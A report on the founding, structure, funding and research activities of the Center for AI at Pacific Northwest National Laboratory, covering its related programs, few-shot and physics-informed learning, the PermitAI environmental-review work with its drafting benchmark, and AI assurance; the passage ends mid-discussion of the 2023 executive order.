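# The Center for AI at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory: founding, structure and role

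## What is the Center for AI, and why did PNNL create it?

The Center for AI @PNNL coordinates artificial intelligence research at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Richland, Washington. Its director, Court Corley, described it in an article for PNNL (2024) as a "virtual research hub" in which researchers stay in the laboratory's existing departments and share computing, software tools and training. The center has no building of its own. PNNL announced it on 14 December 2023, as Cosmic Log's *Pacific Northwest National Lab creates a new AI center* (2023) reported that day.

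That month's issue of PNNL's newsletter, *Currents* (2023), described the center's purpose as coordinating the work of hundreds of scientists on a range of AI projects. Early in 2024 Tom Temin, a radio host at Federal News Network, asked Corley whether the center existed to prevent duplicated effort or would do AI research itself. Corley answered that it would drive research on AI and also apply AI to the laboratory's other work. He added that everyone at PNNL who uses machine learning in their job is "associated with the center". That definition blurs the line between the center's work and the rest of the laboratory's. For example, a power-grid engineer who had trained neural networks for years would have become associated with the center the day it opened, without changing jobs.

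### A government laboratory under a private contractor

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science National Laboratories*, they carry out long-term government missions, often under strict security or safety requirements, and build scientific capabilities beyond the reach of universities and companies. The Office of Science, which funds most of DOE's basic research, oversees ten of the laboratories, including PNNL.

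Contractors run all but one of the 17 national laboratories. These 16 are "federally funded research and development centers" (FFRDCs), a legal form that Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, traces to the Second World War. Officials then believed that government rules made it hard to recruit and keep scientists, and a contractor's employees are exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring. In return for unusual access to government data and facilities, an FFRDC must act in the public interest and avoid conflicts of interest. It may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

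PNNL grew out of the Hanford Site, where the government produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization, runs the laboratory under contract. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Contract Management*, Battelle received the contract on 30 December 1964, and the government has extended it without competition since. In the version that PNNL (2025) published, the current term runs to 30 September 2027 unless DOE extends it or ends it sooner. Federally funded research at PNNL totaled $1.59 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to Gallo.

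Under the contract's statement of work, PNNL's *Description/Specifications/Work Statement* (2026), DOE assigns the missions and programs and authorizes the work, usually project by project. Battelle chooses the methods, and DOE expects it to set up effective management structures and write a long-range vision for the laboratory. Creating an internal AI hub seems to be one use of that freedom. The Office of Science grades its contractors every year, and the grades affect their fees and their chances of a contract extension.

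PNNL organizes its research around three missions, listed in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Are Needed in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's Management* (2026) as scientific discovery, energy resiliency and national security. The energy mission includes keeping the electricity grid reliable, and the security mission includes detecting attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly everything PNNL has published about the center refers to these missions, and Corley has presented AI as a way to serve them.

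### Research money that PNNL directs itself

Most of a national laboratory's money is for sponsors' projects. The main exception is Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), which lets a laboratory fund its own ideas. The practice is as old as the laboratories. According to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, left some research to the laboratories' discretion so that they could respond quickly to new science and keep their best people. DOE made this a formal program in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991.

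The money comes from overhead, a small percentage that a laboratory adds to the cost of its work, including work for other federal agencies. The laboratory pools this money, and its researchers compete for it. Projects go through peer review, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD)*, and DOE must agree to each one before work begins. A 2014 law capped the pool at 6 percent of the funds that DOE provides, though the three nuclear weapons laboratories now have a separate range of 5 to 7 percent.

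PNNL stays well under the ceiling. In fiscal year 2025 it spent $47.35 million on LDRD, or 2.99 percent of its cost base, compared with 4.25 percent for the 17 laboratories together. The money funded 229 projects at an average of about $207,000 each, while the average across all the laboratories was about $380,000.

These figures cover every field of science and a year well after the center's founding, but they still help explain the problem Corley described. A laboratory that divides its discretionary money among a couple of hundred small projects, and does the rest of its work for many different sponsors, will tend to develop expertise in separate places. Sponsors outside DOE accounted for $421 million of PNNL's $1.58 billion in costs that year. LDRD can also bring work together. Before the center existed, PNNL used it to fund a deep-learning program that spanned dozens of projects.

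### Why PNNL founded the center

The reason Corley gave most often for creating the center was that PNNL's AI work was scattered. "There are pockets of AI research and AI engineering all across the laboratory," he told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, in January 2024. Bringing those people into one hub would let PNNL set priorities for infrastructure, tools and training across the laboratory. In remarks that GeekWire reported on the day the center was announced, he had made a similar case for a "lab-wide strategy" and said it was hard to find an area of the laboratory that AI had not touched.

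Corley estimated in January 2024 that one-fifth of PNNL's scientists and engineers were using AI. He told Federal News Network that the laboratory had roughly 6,000 staff, about two-thirds of them scientists or engineers, so his estimate implies around 800 people. That fits the "hundreds" in PNNL's newsletter, but one-fifth is a round number, and Corley did not explain how he reached it. The estimate also combines people who design new AI methods with people who apply existing ones; his examples were engineers working on grid resilience and scientists studying how biological molecules function.

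The second reason was timing. PNNL had worked on data analysis since the 1990s and on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) for about a decade. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and during 2023 generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) spread through business and government. Corley called the change "an exceptional phase shift" in where and how people use AI. "The field is moving at light speed," he said at the announcement, and PNNL had to move quickly to stay at the frontier. PNNL did not yet know where the new systems would be most useful. In the January interview, Corley said the laboratory was in an exploratory phase, testing, among other things, whether tools from Microsoft and Amazon could handle both computational chemistry and AI workloads.

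The need for computing power was a practical reason to share resources. Corley told Temin that training the largest models takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculation. A $207,000 project can't pay for anything close to that. The center was to give its associates access to PNNL's own computing infrastructure and, through partnerships, to that of the large cloud companies. Corley also wanted the center to show outsiders what the laboratory was doing in AI. That is a reasonable aim for an institution that depends on sponsors, but it is separate from improving the research.

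All of this is the founder's account. Temin raised the risk of the same work going on "in six different places", and Corley did not give an example of two PNNL teams duplicating each other's work. The way PNNL receives and divides its money makes it plausible that work was scattered, but it does not show how much harm this did, or that a hub was a better remedy than, say, a larger computing budget.

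The center's stated purpose largely avoids an older criticism of national laboratories, "mission creep," in which a laboratory moves into a fashionable field that other organizations already cover well. Gallo cites a DOE task force that warned in 1995 against using the laboratories' skills to justify such expansion. An AI center might seem to invite this criticism, because by late 2023 private companies were building the leading general-purpose AI models, and a government laboratory in Richland had no obvious reason to join them. But GeekWire reported that the center was meant to strengthen PNNL's traditional areas of work, not to produce a better chatbot. Corley argued that success in chat had not yet carried over to biology or materials, where he thought more research was needed. The criticism applies more strongly to the center's other goal, advancing AI itself. The case for that work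 depends on whether PNNL takes on problems that companies neglect, such as building models that must obey known physical laws.

### The aims of 2023 and the mission today

When PNNL announced the center, it listed several aims. One was secure and trustworthy AI, on which its scientists would work with DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. GeekWire summarized that plan with the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which is also in the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. PNNL also wanted to develop an "AI-ready" workforce, use AI in its own daily operations and study how people and AI programs can best work together. The remaining aim was autonomous experimentation, in which AI directs instruments or robots, analyzes the results and chooses the next test. Corley told GeekWire that this would speed up research without replacing researchers, because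 the experiments would still need their ingenuity and theoretical understanding.

On its current page for the center, PNNL describes a research agenda on the "foundations and emerging frontiers of AI", with applications in science, security and energy resilience. It also lists four core activities, which overlap with the 2023 aims less than one might expect.

| Aim in December 2023 | Place in the current mission |
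|---|---|
| Secure and trustworthy AI | Not a core activity; "project governance" may cover part of it |
| AI-ready workforce | Kept as a "mission-capable" workforce, with recruitment added |
| AI in PNNL's daily operations | Not named |
| Teamwork between people and AI | Not named |
| Autonomous experimentation | Not a core activity; PNNL mentions it among its publications and its work for DOE's Genesis Mission |
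| No equivalent in the list of aims | Advice to projects and access to infrastructure |
| No equivalent in the list of aims | Partnerships, outreach and communications |

The 2023 list was mostly subjects to study or uses to develop, whereas today's is mostly services: the center helps projects obtain computing, advises them, recruits and trains people, and represents PNNL's AI work to partners. The other core activity, advancing the state of the art in AI, is broad enough to include any of the old research aims. *Chief Scientist for Artificial Intelligence*, Corley's PNNL staff profile, describes the center in much the same way. The newer wording is closer to the reasons Corley gave in his first interviews, when he talked more about infrastructure, tools and training than about any single research topic.

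In November 2025, DOE launched the Genesis Mission, a program to link its laboratories' computers, instruments and data through AI. The center's connection to it is therefore new, and PNNL now names both in the first sentence of the page.

Trustworthy AI is the most notable omission from the core activities. In his May 2024 article, Corley still called it a focus of the center, especially for AI in the power grid and other critical infrastructure. He used the term "AI assurance" for checking that a system does what its makers expect, and he included cybersecurity in it. He gave similar prominence to workforce training, which remains a core activity. He reported that PNNL-taught boot camps had already trained hundreds of people, some from the government agencies that sponsor the lab's research, but he did not separate the camps held before the center's launch from later ones.

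A rewritten web page is weak evidence that the research itself has changed. PNNL's profile of Corley still opens with his work to make AI "more reliable, safe, and secure" and lists assured AI among his areas of expertise. But the center's public commitment to trustworthy AI has changed. In 2023, an outsider could have cited the center's own stated aims when asking what it had done about trustworthy AI. The current core activities provide much less basis for that question.

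## Who runs the center, and how does it relate to PNNL's other AI programs?

PNNL lists Court Corley as director of the Center for AI, Quentin Kreilmann as deputy director and Cahley Jaekel as operations lead. Corley is also PNNL's chief scientist for AI and belongs to its AI and Data Analytics Division, one of the departments whose work the center coordinates. GeekWire reported that he finished a doctorate in computer science and engineering in 2009 and has worked on data analysis and AI at PNNL since.

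Kreilmann, whom PNNL still described as a project manager in May 2024, now handles AI strategy, adoption and governance across the laboratory. He builds teams of AI and data specialists from different departments and develops partnerships with large technology companies. He also advises federal agencies and other FFRDCs on buying and introducing AI. Jaekel turns the center's plans into working procedures. Her job includes clarifying roles and reducing friction between parts of PNNL, which probably takes much of her time because the hub's members all report to managers outside it.

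Deb Gracio succeeded Steven Ashby as PNNL's director on 1 October 2025, after the center had opened. The center's current mission statement mentions the Genesis Mission, which DOE launched that November, so PNNL wrote the statement after Gracio became director. That timing alone doesn't show that Gracio reshaped the center.

### What the four core activities involve

The first core activity that PNNL lists for the center is advancing AI "through research and capability development". At a national laboratory, developing a capability usually means building tools and expertise that later projects can use. Only this activity could make the center a research organization in its own right. Corley told Federal News Network that the center would "be driving AI research", but PNNL does not identify any research project on the center's main page as the center's own.

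The second activity, building the AI workforce, covers recruitment and training. The center has a subcommittee on AI literacy, led by Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist. According to PNNL (2024), the center supported development of an "AI literacy accelerator" that year for the Battelle Digital Resource Center, an information-sharing platform for the national laboratories that Battelle manages. At least some of the center's training work was therefore for people outside Richland. PNNL did not say how many people had used the accelerator.

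The third activity is supporting projects. This includes "provisioning" (setting up the computing and software a project needs), access to infrastructure, and "project governance". PNNL does not define project governance on the page, but the term normally means rules about which models and data a project may use, and who approves them. A second subcommittee deals with data governance. PNNL credits it and the literacy group with promoting good practice in generative AI and better management of "AI-ready" data, which is consistent and well documented enough for a model to use without a specialist first cleaning it up by hand. The rules for sharing data can matter as much as its format at PNNL, which studies nuclear weapons programs as well as clouds.

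The last activity combines partnerships, outreach and what PNNL calls "internal integration", which presumably means connecting its own teams. The center publishes a newsletter, *AI Insights*, on LinkedIn. In 2024, its logo appeared at an event on large language models (systems trained on text, such as those behind ChatGPT) that PNNL hosted with the chip company Nvidia.

### The programs that came before

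PNNL has worked on data analytics and visualization since the 1990s, but the center's closest forerunner was an internal program called Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery. PNNL calls this kind of program an "investment". Each investment has a theme, a leader and its own funding, usually from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD).

The program was running by November 2017, when Georgia Tech's *CSE Seminar with Nathan Hodas, Senior Research Scientist, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory* (2017) introduced Hodas as helping to lead it. Corley was also a co-leader. *Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Corley, Hodas and colleagues, 2018), an article that shares the program's name, discussed learning models from data, recovering scientific laws from those models, applying deep learning to networks of connected items, and making it work at large scale. In his Georgia Tech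 talk, Hodas set out to rebut the common beliefs that deep learning is an unexplainable black box and that it always needs enormous datasets.

In Corley's profile, PNNL credits the investment with dozens of projects, a "significant increase" in AI publications and the recruitment of new AI specialists, but gives no figures. Other documents from the period show how widely deep learning had spread, but not which work the investment paid for. The contents list of PNNL's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) on its LDRD projects has four titles that mention deep learning, under mathematics and computing, materials science and physics. One of these projects applies it to neutrino detectors.

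PNNL's newspaper column *Richland Scientists are Teaching Computers to Learn* (2019) reported several deep-learning results. One tool, which PNNL tested on data from more than 5,000 patients, was approaching radiologists' 80 percent accuracy at identifying breast cancer in screening images. Another separated radioactive decay signals from background noise with 99 to 100 percent accuracy. The column is too short to show how hard those tests were, and PNNL did not connect either result to the investment.

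The next program, the Center for Artificial Intelligence-Focused Architectures and Algorithms (ARIAA), had a confusingly similar name. It was a $5.5 million collaboration between PNNL, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico and Georgia Tech. According to Cosmic Log's *PNNL plays role in new AI research center* (2019), DOE created it, and PNNL scientist Roberto Gioiosa directed its strategy and research. PNNL's *Artificial Intelligence* described the team as exploring uses of AI for DOE's needs in areas such as cybersecurity and network analysis. PNNL created the 2023 center itself, and that center covers every field in the laboratory, so it is not ARIAA under a new name.

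PNNL also set up an initiative called Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science (MARS). According to PNNL's *Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science*, MARS aims to develop models that draw on knowledge of a scientific field and whose reasoning a scientist can interpret, even when information is incomplete. This research is more fundamental than any service the center lists.

One example is Mega AI, which PNNL's website lists among the MARS projects. Maria Glenski's team started from the observation that general-purpose models often do worse in specialized fields, partly because the vocabulary is different. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the team trained its own models for climate science and chemistry, with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The training data included 0.87 terabytes of scientific text and databases of about 110,000 molecules.

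The team found that models trained on scientific material from the start performed better than general-language models, including those it had trained further on the same collection. It also wanted models that PNNL could run on its own machines, because companies may restrict how users adapt commercial models and may not disclose what went into their training. In fiscal year 2024, the project turned to cybersecurity and computer code, using targeted fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for particular tasks. That fiscal year began in October 2023, so PNNL announced the center while this work was under way. PNNL does not mention any role for the center in its description of Mega AI.

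### The Generative AI investment

The Generative AI investment is probably the PNNL AI program most important to the center. Corley launched it before he took charge of the center. Hodas, who had worked with him on the deep-learning program, now leads the investment, and Tom Grimes is its chief scientist, according to PNNL's *Generative AI*. The program's email address includes "LDRD", which strongly suggests that Laboratory Directed Research and Development funds it.

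PNNL divides the investment into three "thrusts" and lists 39 projects under them, two with the same title. The first thrust used Microsoft's Azure Quantum Elements, a cloud service for chemistry and materials research. Its five projects include ChemReasoner, which searches a language model's knowledge for promising catalysts and uses quantum-chemical calculations as feedback on the candidates. The second and largest thrust applies generative AI across PNNL's missions, from power-grid data and protein design to tracing illicit finance. PNNL says this thrust is meant to find out the "value (or not)" of generative AI in these fields. One of its projects, AutoLabs, is meant to automate the design of chemistry experiments.

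The third thrust, Scientific Progress in AI Research and Knowledge (SPARK), studies AI itself. One of its seven projects looks for "fingerprints" in a model's files without running the model. Another uses questions from mathematics to test what generative AI can do.

PNNL gives no total budget on the investment's pages. At PNNL's average cost per LDRD project in fiscal year 2025, 39 projects would cost about $8 million for one year. This is only a guide to scale, since the projects may not have run at the same time and some may have been much smaller than average.

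PNNL names the Center for AI as one of the investment's partners. Their roles are fairly distinct. The investment pays for chosen research projects, while the center offers services that those projects and many others can use. Both also represent PNNL. When the laboratory joined a federal taskforce on testing AI models in 2024, it sent Baweja, from the center's literacy subcommittee, and Hodas, from the investment.

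### Two newer centers

PNNL has since created two more centers whose work overlaps with the Center for AI's. The first is the Center for Continuum Computing (C3), directed by Scott Godwin and introduced in May 2025 in *PNNL Launches a New Center for Continuum Computing* (Mitchell-Jones, 2025). The "continuum" runs from small computers attached to instruments, through PNNL's own high-performance machines, to commercial cloud services. C3 is meant to let researchers use all of these without having to learn the logistics of each.

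C3 serves all kinds of scientific computing, not just AI, but it overlaps with the Center for AI, which promises "infrastructure access". Both centers also rely on partnerships with the large cloud companies. A biologist who needed graphics processors to train a model could ask either one, and PNNL did not explain at the launch how they would divide such requests. It would be sensible for C3 to provide the computing and the Center for AI to advise on the model, but that is a guess.

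The Center for Robotics and Autonomy, which PNNL (2026) presented in August 2026, overlaps with the Center for AI in research as well as services. The robotics center's director, Bob Runkle, wants autonomy to "touch every experiment in five years". His center is building ARCADIA, a software platform that connects AI agents, laboratory robots and data so that a scientist can control an experiment in ordinary language. According to PNNL, programming a robot to move laboratory equipment used to require detailed code for every movement, but language models can now do the programming in minutes. People still choose the questions, and the system includes checkpoints where a scientist confirms an agent's actions or conclusions before work continues.

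Autonomous experimentation was one of the Center for AI's aims in 2023. It now has a separate center with its own director and a published budget of more than $5 million a year through the Foundational Autonomy Investment. That is equivalent to more than a tenth of PNNL's total LDRD spending in fiscal year 2025. With this money, Runkle's center can build shared equipment and software itself instead of encouraging other people's projects to work together.

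Malachi Schram, who leads the development of ARCADIA, said there was a lot of work on AI agents across PNNL and that "we would like to learn what everybody is doing". Corley had said much the same about AI in general when he explained the need for a hub. One explanation for the repeated need is that agents are new, so teams scattered across the laboratory took them up after 2023 and the coordination had to start again. Another is that the Center for AI lacked the money or authority to bring this work together. PNNL did not mention the Center for AI in the ARCADIA announcement, so it is hard to know which explanation is closer to the truth.

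The table covers what PNNL and, for ARIAA, Cosmic Log published when introducing each program.

| Program | Published funding | Stated link to the Center for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery | No amount; an LDRD investment | Earlier program; Corley co-led it |
| ARIAA | $5.5 million | None; announced in 2019 |
| MARS, including Mega AI | None | None |
| Generative AI investment | No amount; apparently LDRD | Partner |
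| Center for Continuum Computing | None | None |
| Center for Robotics and Autonomy | More than $5 million a year | None |

### Telling the center's work from the laboratory's

The Generative AI investment funds AutoLabs, for example, and scientists from PNNL's research departments carry it out. The Center for AI might help them get computing time, advise them on governance or publicize the results, and anyone on the team who uses machine learning is "associated with the center" by Corley's definition. If AutoLabs succeeds, PNNL could fairly mention it in an account of the investment, the department or the center, although the center would not have paid for the research or performed it.

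PNNL's writing often doesn't distinguish between these roles. In his May 2024 article, Corley wrote that scientists "at the Center" were using deep learning and generative AI to achieve original results. His main example was a new method for managing power grids, which he called "Lab-developed". That term credits PNNL but doesn't show whether the center had any part in the work.

The center's news page is an even less reliable guide. The version that runs to August 2025 begins with a story about an offshore wind buoy from February 2017, almost seven years before PNNL announced the center. More than half of PNNL's items there are older than the center, including ARIAA's launch in 2019 and a 2021 item about using AI to create beer recipes. Later items include the launch of C3, a separate unit, and a story about students at the National Science Bowl. PNNL seems to use the page as a general feed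 of news about AI and computing, with some other science mixed in, so an item's presence there is not evidence that the center funded, performed or even assisted the work. A specific statement about the center's role is better evidence. In the case of the literacy accelerator, PNNL credits the center only with supporting its development.

PNNL gives no budget, headcount or charter for the center on the center's main, leadership or news pages. A budget would help show how much the center could have done. In its *Ten-Year-Plans for the Office of Science National Laboratories*, DOE puts PNNL's staff at 5,105 full-time equivalents and its operating costs at $1.47 billion in fiscal year 2023, but those totals cover the whole laboratory in the year before the center opened. The closest figure to a headcount is the around 800 associates implied by Corley's early estimate. They were users of machine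 learning with jobs elsewhere in PNNL, so the number of people who run the center is probably much closer to the three on its leadership page.

The lack of a public charter matters most for "project governance". A charter would normally state what the center may decide and who it answers to. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Corley's team could stop a project that used an unreliable model or unsuitable data, or only advise against it.

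## What research does the center coordinate, and what has it done on trustworthy AI?

The Center for AI has helped fund at least one research project, a chemistry study meant to speed up nuclear investigations, according to PNNL's *Scientists Investigate Use of AI to Speed Analysis of Nuclear Materials* (2025). PNNL did not say how much the center contributed. Much of the other research that PNNL associates with the center has separate sponsors.

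In his May 2024 article for PNNL, Corley presented two AI methods as particular strengths of the laboratory. Few-shot learning lets a model recognize a new category from a handful of labeled examples. Physics-informed machine learning trains a model to fit data while staying consistent with known physical laws. Both help when data are scarce, which is common in PNNL's fields, where there may be few images of a rare crystal defect, for example.

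### Few-shot learning under the microscope

A scanning transmission electron microscope sends a fine beam of electrons through a thin sample and can show individual columns of atoms. Materials scientists often want to know how much of an image is taken up by each structure, such as a crystal layer or a type of particle. Marking the structures by hand is slow. A conventional neural network can mark them, but it usually needs a large set of labeled images, and new labels whenever the scientist's question changes.

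PNNL data scientists and microscopists developed a few-shot alternative, mainly with LDRD money. Their program cuts an image into a grid of small squares, or "chips", and the user picks a few chips as examples of each structure. A neural network already trained on ordinary photographs converts each chip into a list of numbers, called a vector, and similar-looking chips tend to have similar vectors. The program averages the vectors of each structure's examples to get a "prototype", then gives every other chip the label of the nearest prototype.

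Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with made-up values (the real vectors are much longer). Three examples of structure A have the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), so A's prototype, their average, is (2, 2). The examples of structure B average to (5, 6). A new chip at (5, 2) is 3 units from A's prototype and 4 units from B's, so the program labels it A. The program also turns the distances into probabilities, giving A e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or about 73 percent.

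The network can handle a new structure without retraining if it is given a few more examples. In tests on three oxide materials, five to eight chips per structure were enough to produce results that looked comparable to an expert's, and an ordinary laptop could process a chip in about half a second. On one image with uneven contrast, the method separated two regions that standard brightness-based techniques could not.

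The team judged these results mostly by eye because no standard labeled dataset existed, and the program mislabeled some chips. It also has to put every chip into one of the user's categories, so it will mislabel an unexpected structure unless the user has added a category for unknowns.

*An Automated Scanning Transmission Electron Microscope Guided by Sparse Data Analytics* (2021) described a microscope connected to the few-shot classifier. After a user supplies two to ten examples, the classifier analyzes data from the microscope, and the results help control the instrument. This was an early form of the autonomous experimentation that the center later adopted as an aim. Meyers, Bilbrey and colleagues (2026) described an internship project that added X-ray measurements to PNNL's classifier, pyCHIP, to make its labels more accurate. Corley wrote that PNNL also uses few-shot learning to analyze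 geospatial data for its work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Physics-informed machine learning

Training a neural network normally means reducing the gap between its predictions and the measurements. The usual physics-informed version adds a second term to the total that training tries to minimize:

total error = data error + λ × physics error

The data error is the average squared gap between predictions and measurements. The physics error is the average squared amount by which the predictions break a known equation. Researchers can calculate the physics error at any point, including where they have no measurements. They also choose λ (lambda), which sets how much weight the physics error gets.

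Suppose a radioactive sample, again with illustrative numbers, decays at a rate of 0.5 times the remaining amount per hour. If u is the amount in grams and t is the time in hours, du/dt + 0.5u should equal zero. Someone measures 10 grams at the start and 4 grams after two hours.

The straight line u = 10 − 3t passes through both measurements, so its data error is zero. But for this line, the left side of the equation equals 2 at the start, 0.5 after one hour and −1 after two hours, so the physics error is (4 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 1.75. The true decay curve, u = 10e^(−0.5t), obeys the equation exactly but gives 3.68 grams after two hours instead of the measured 4, so its data error is about 0.05.

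If the weight λ is 1, the curve has the lower total error, 0.05 against 1.75 for the line. If λ is 0.01, the line has the lower total error, 0.0175 against 0.05, even though it predicts that the sample will weigh −2 grams after four hours. The choice of weight can determine whether the physics has any effect. Even a large weight only discourages violations, so a trained model can still violate the physical law in conditions that its developers didn't check. If the equation itself is wrong, a large weight makes the model worse.

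Corley's main example of this approach was the grid-management method mentioned earlier, which he called a "gray box". A gray box combines a black-box model, which learns only from data, with a white-box model, which consists of equations that people wrote down. He wrote that encoding physics improves accuracy, but he gave no figures for the grid method.

### Drafting environmental reviews

PNNL's PermitAI project applies language models to the paperwork for federal environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to review the environmental effects of projects such as power lines and mines. Past reviews were stored in separate agency computer systems, often in formats that software could not easily process.

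According to Tri-Cities Business News, a 2023 White House executive order directed DOE to use AI to speed up permitting. PNNL staff received $300,000 for a pilot, PolicyAI, and collected 28,212 documents from 2,917 reviews. In December 2024, PNNL (2024) announced another $10 million for the project. By the following August, the collection had grown to about 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Ushers in a New Era for Faster, Better Federal Permitting* (2025). More than 200 federal reviewers were then trying out a search tool built on it. PNNL data scientists Sameera Horawalavithana and Sai Munikoti lead the team, and DOE's Office of Policy has been its main sponsor.

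The team has also tested whether AI can write parts of an environmental review. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues) contains 102 drafting tasks based on published environmental impact statements. Nineteen specialists wrote the instructions and a grading guide for each task. The researchers compared three coding agents, which are AI systems that can open files, search documents and revise their own work, with simpler systems that retrieved relevant passages and wrote a draft from them. Three language models graded the drafts from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partially correct and 4 mostly correct. Specialists checked the agents' drafts for 25 of the tasks.

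| System | AI graders, overall | AI graders, accuracy | Human specialists, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3.75 | 3.47 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 3.27 | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 2.90 | 2.62 | 3.43 |
| GPT-5 with passage retrieval, the best simpler system | 2.41 | 1.90 | Not graded |

The agents were clearly better than the simpler systems, but Acharya and colleagues identified factual accuracy as the main obstacle to relying on them. The human scores probably overstate the agents' performance, because each agent wrote several drafts per task and the specialists saw only the one that the AI graders had scored highest. The specialists also ranked Gemini CLI above Codex CLI, while the AI graders ranked Codex CLI higher, which is a reason not to rely on automated grading for close comparisons. All three companies have since released stronger models, so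 the scores are an outdated measure of what AI can do.

OpenAI (2026), which employs one of the paper's authors, made the stronger claim that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15 percent of drafting time. The main text of the paper does not include that estimate. It reports that the agents took about 8 to 14 minutes per task on average, but not how long a person would need to check and correct the result. OpenAI also acknowledged that models may not point out incomplete or outdated source material unless told to. In a real review, an agency may not know in advance that a source is out of date.

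Errors in environmental reviews can affect people who live near a proposed mine or road. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, an environmental group, agreed that searchable records could help the public as well as agencies, but argued that public oversight had to keep up with the new tools. PNNL expects people to stay in charge of the reviews. In June 2026, when the search tool covered more than 140,000 documents, Anurag Acharya still described human oversight as necessary, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

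### Testing AI in a grid control room

In July 2026, PNNL (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to develop and test AI tools for electricity grid operators. PNNL's grid specialists will run the tests in the laboratory's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which simulates a utility's control room. The work supports EVE@PNNL, a broader effort that PNNL (2026) introduced in May to bring AI into grid operations.

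Part of the problem is that electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and a large data center can change its demand within tens of milliseconds. Todd Hay, a PNNL data and software engineering researcher, said people cannot operate at that speed and need automated help. A chatbot alone would be a poor choice because language models sometimes produce false answers. AWS is supplying "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines the pattern recognition of machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, in this case about how electricity flows. Such a system might help an operator decide which lines to switch off during a wildfire.

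The announcement describes plans and reports no results. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the work, because it both runs large data centers and sells the AI tools that might help the grid cope with them. That makes PNNL's testing more important, and it would be useful if the laboratory published the scenarios in which the tools failed.

### Chemistry for nuclear investigations

After a nuclear explosion, investigators would analyze the debris to work out what kind of device had exploded and where its materials came from. They often dissolve samples in nitric acid and separate the elements chemically. Knowing how strongly nitrate from the acid binds to each metal helps them plan the separations. Chemists express this binding strength as a "stability constant".

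Nic Uhnak, a PNNL radiochemist, led a project to calculate these constants by computer. *On the stability constants of metal–nitrate complexes in aqueous solutions* (Dinpajooh, Hightower and colleagues, 2025) covers six ions of iron, strontium, cerium and uranium. For each ion, the team had to find the lowest-energy arrangement of metal, water and nitrate. Their software searched many arrangements with a fast, approximate method, then recalculated the promising ones with density functional theory, which models electrons more slowly but more accurately. It also simulated the motion of the atoms to check that the best candidate was stable. After the team corrected for systematic errors, the results agreed well with the available experimental data.

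The paper mainly describes quantum chemistry run on Microsoft's cloud computers. Machine-learning models are one optional source of starting arrangements, and Dinpajooh and colleagues left the generative AI approach to future studies. PNNL nevertheless presented the work as a use of generative AI and machine learning, and quoted Dinpajooh on how generative AI reduces the time needed to explore the possibilities. The work used a large computing system, which PNNL reported had 230 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors and 55 terabytes of memory in total.

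The study produced a useful chemical result, but it is weak evidence that AI has sped up nuclear forensics. PNNL did not report a measured saving in laboratory time, and Uhnak himself called the paper "a baby step". The Generative AI investment and the Center for Continuum Computing also funded the work, so the Center for AI's contribution may have been small.

### What PNNL means by AI assurance

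In PNNL's May 2024 article, Corley included verification, validation and accountability in AI assurance, along with cybersecurity. In the wildfire example, verification would check that the software meets its specification, for instance by never recommending a plan that overloads a power line. Validation would check that it helps operators make good decisions in a realistic fire. Cybersecurity would protect it from an attacker who feeds it false sensor readings, and accountability would require a record of who approved a shutoff and why.

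High average accuracy isn't enough for this kind of work, because a model could perform well on thousands of ordinary days and still fail in a rare emergency, when operators need it most and a mistake could cut power to hospitals or water pumps.

PNNL's page *Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes interactive tools the lab has built to help a model's users, as well as its developers, examine it more closely. An analyst can change the inputs, compare several models, see which examples each one gets wrong, and check whether performance differs between groups of people. The tools need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they should help an agency that buys a model from a company and cannot inspect its internal parameters. PNNL does not report on the page how often the tools have caught a serious fault.

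According to PNNL (2024), center members Marisa DeCillis and Luke Richards also spoke at a June 2024 workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy think tank at Georgetown University, and contributed to its report on protecting critical infrastructure. DeCillis pointed out that a large electric company can hire AI specialists, while a small rural one may have to retrain its computer staff. Richards, who leads PNNL projects on assured AI, warned that using AI across office computers and the systems that control physical equipment could leak information between them.

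### The 2023 executive order and the TRAINS Taskforce

When PNNL founded the center, trustworthy AI was a White House priority. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI, and DOE to develop ways to evaluate whether models could create nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. DOE's task suited the national laboratories. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

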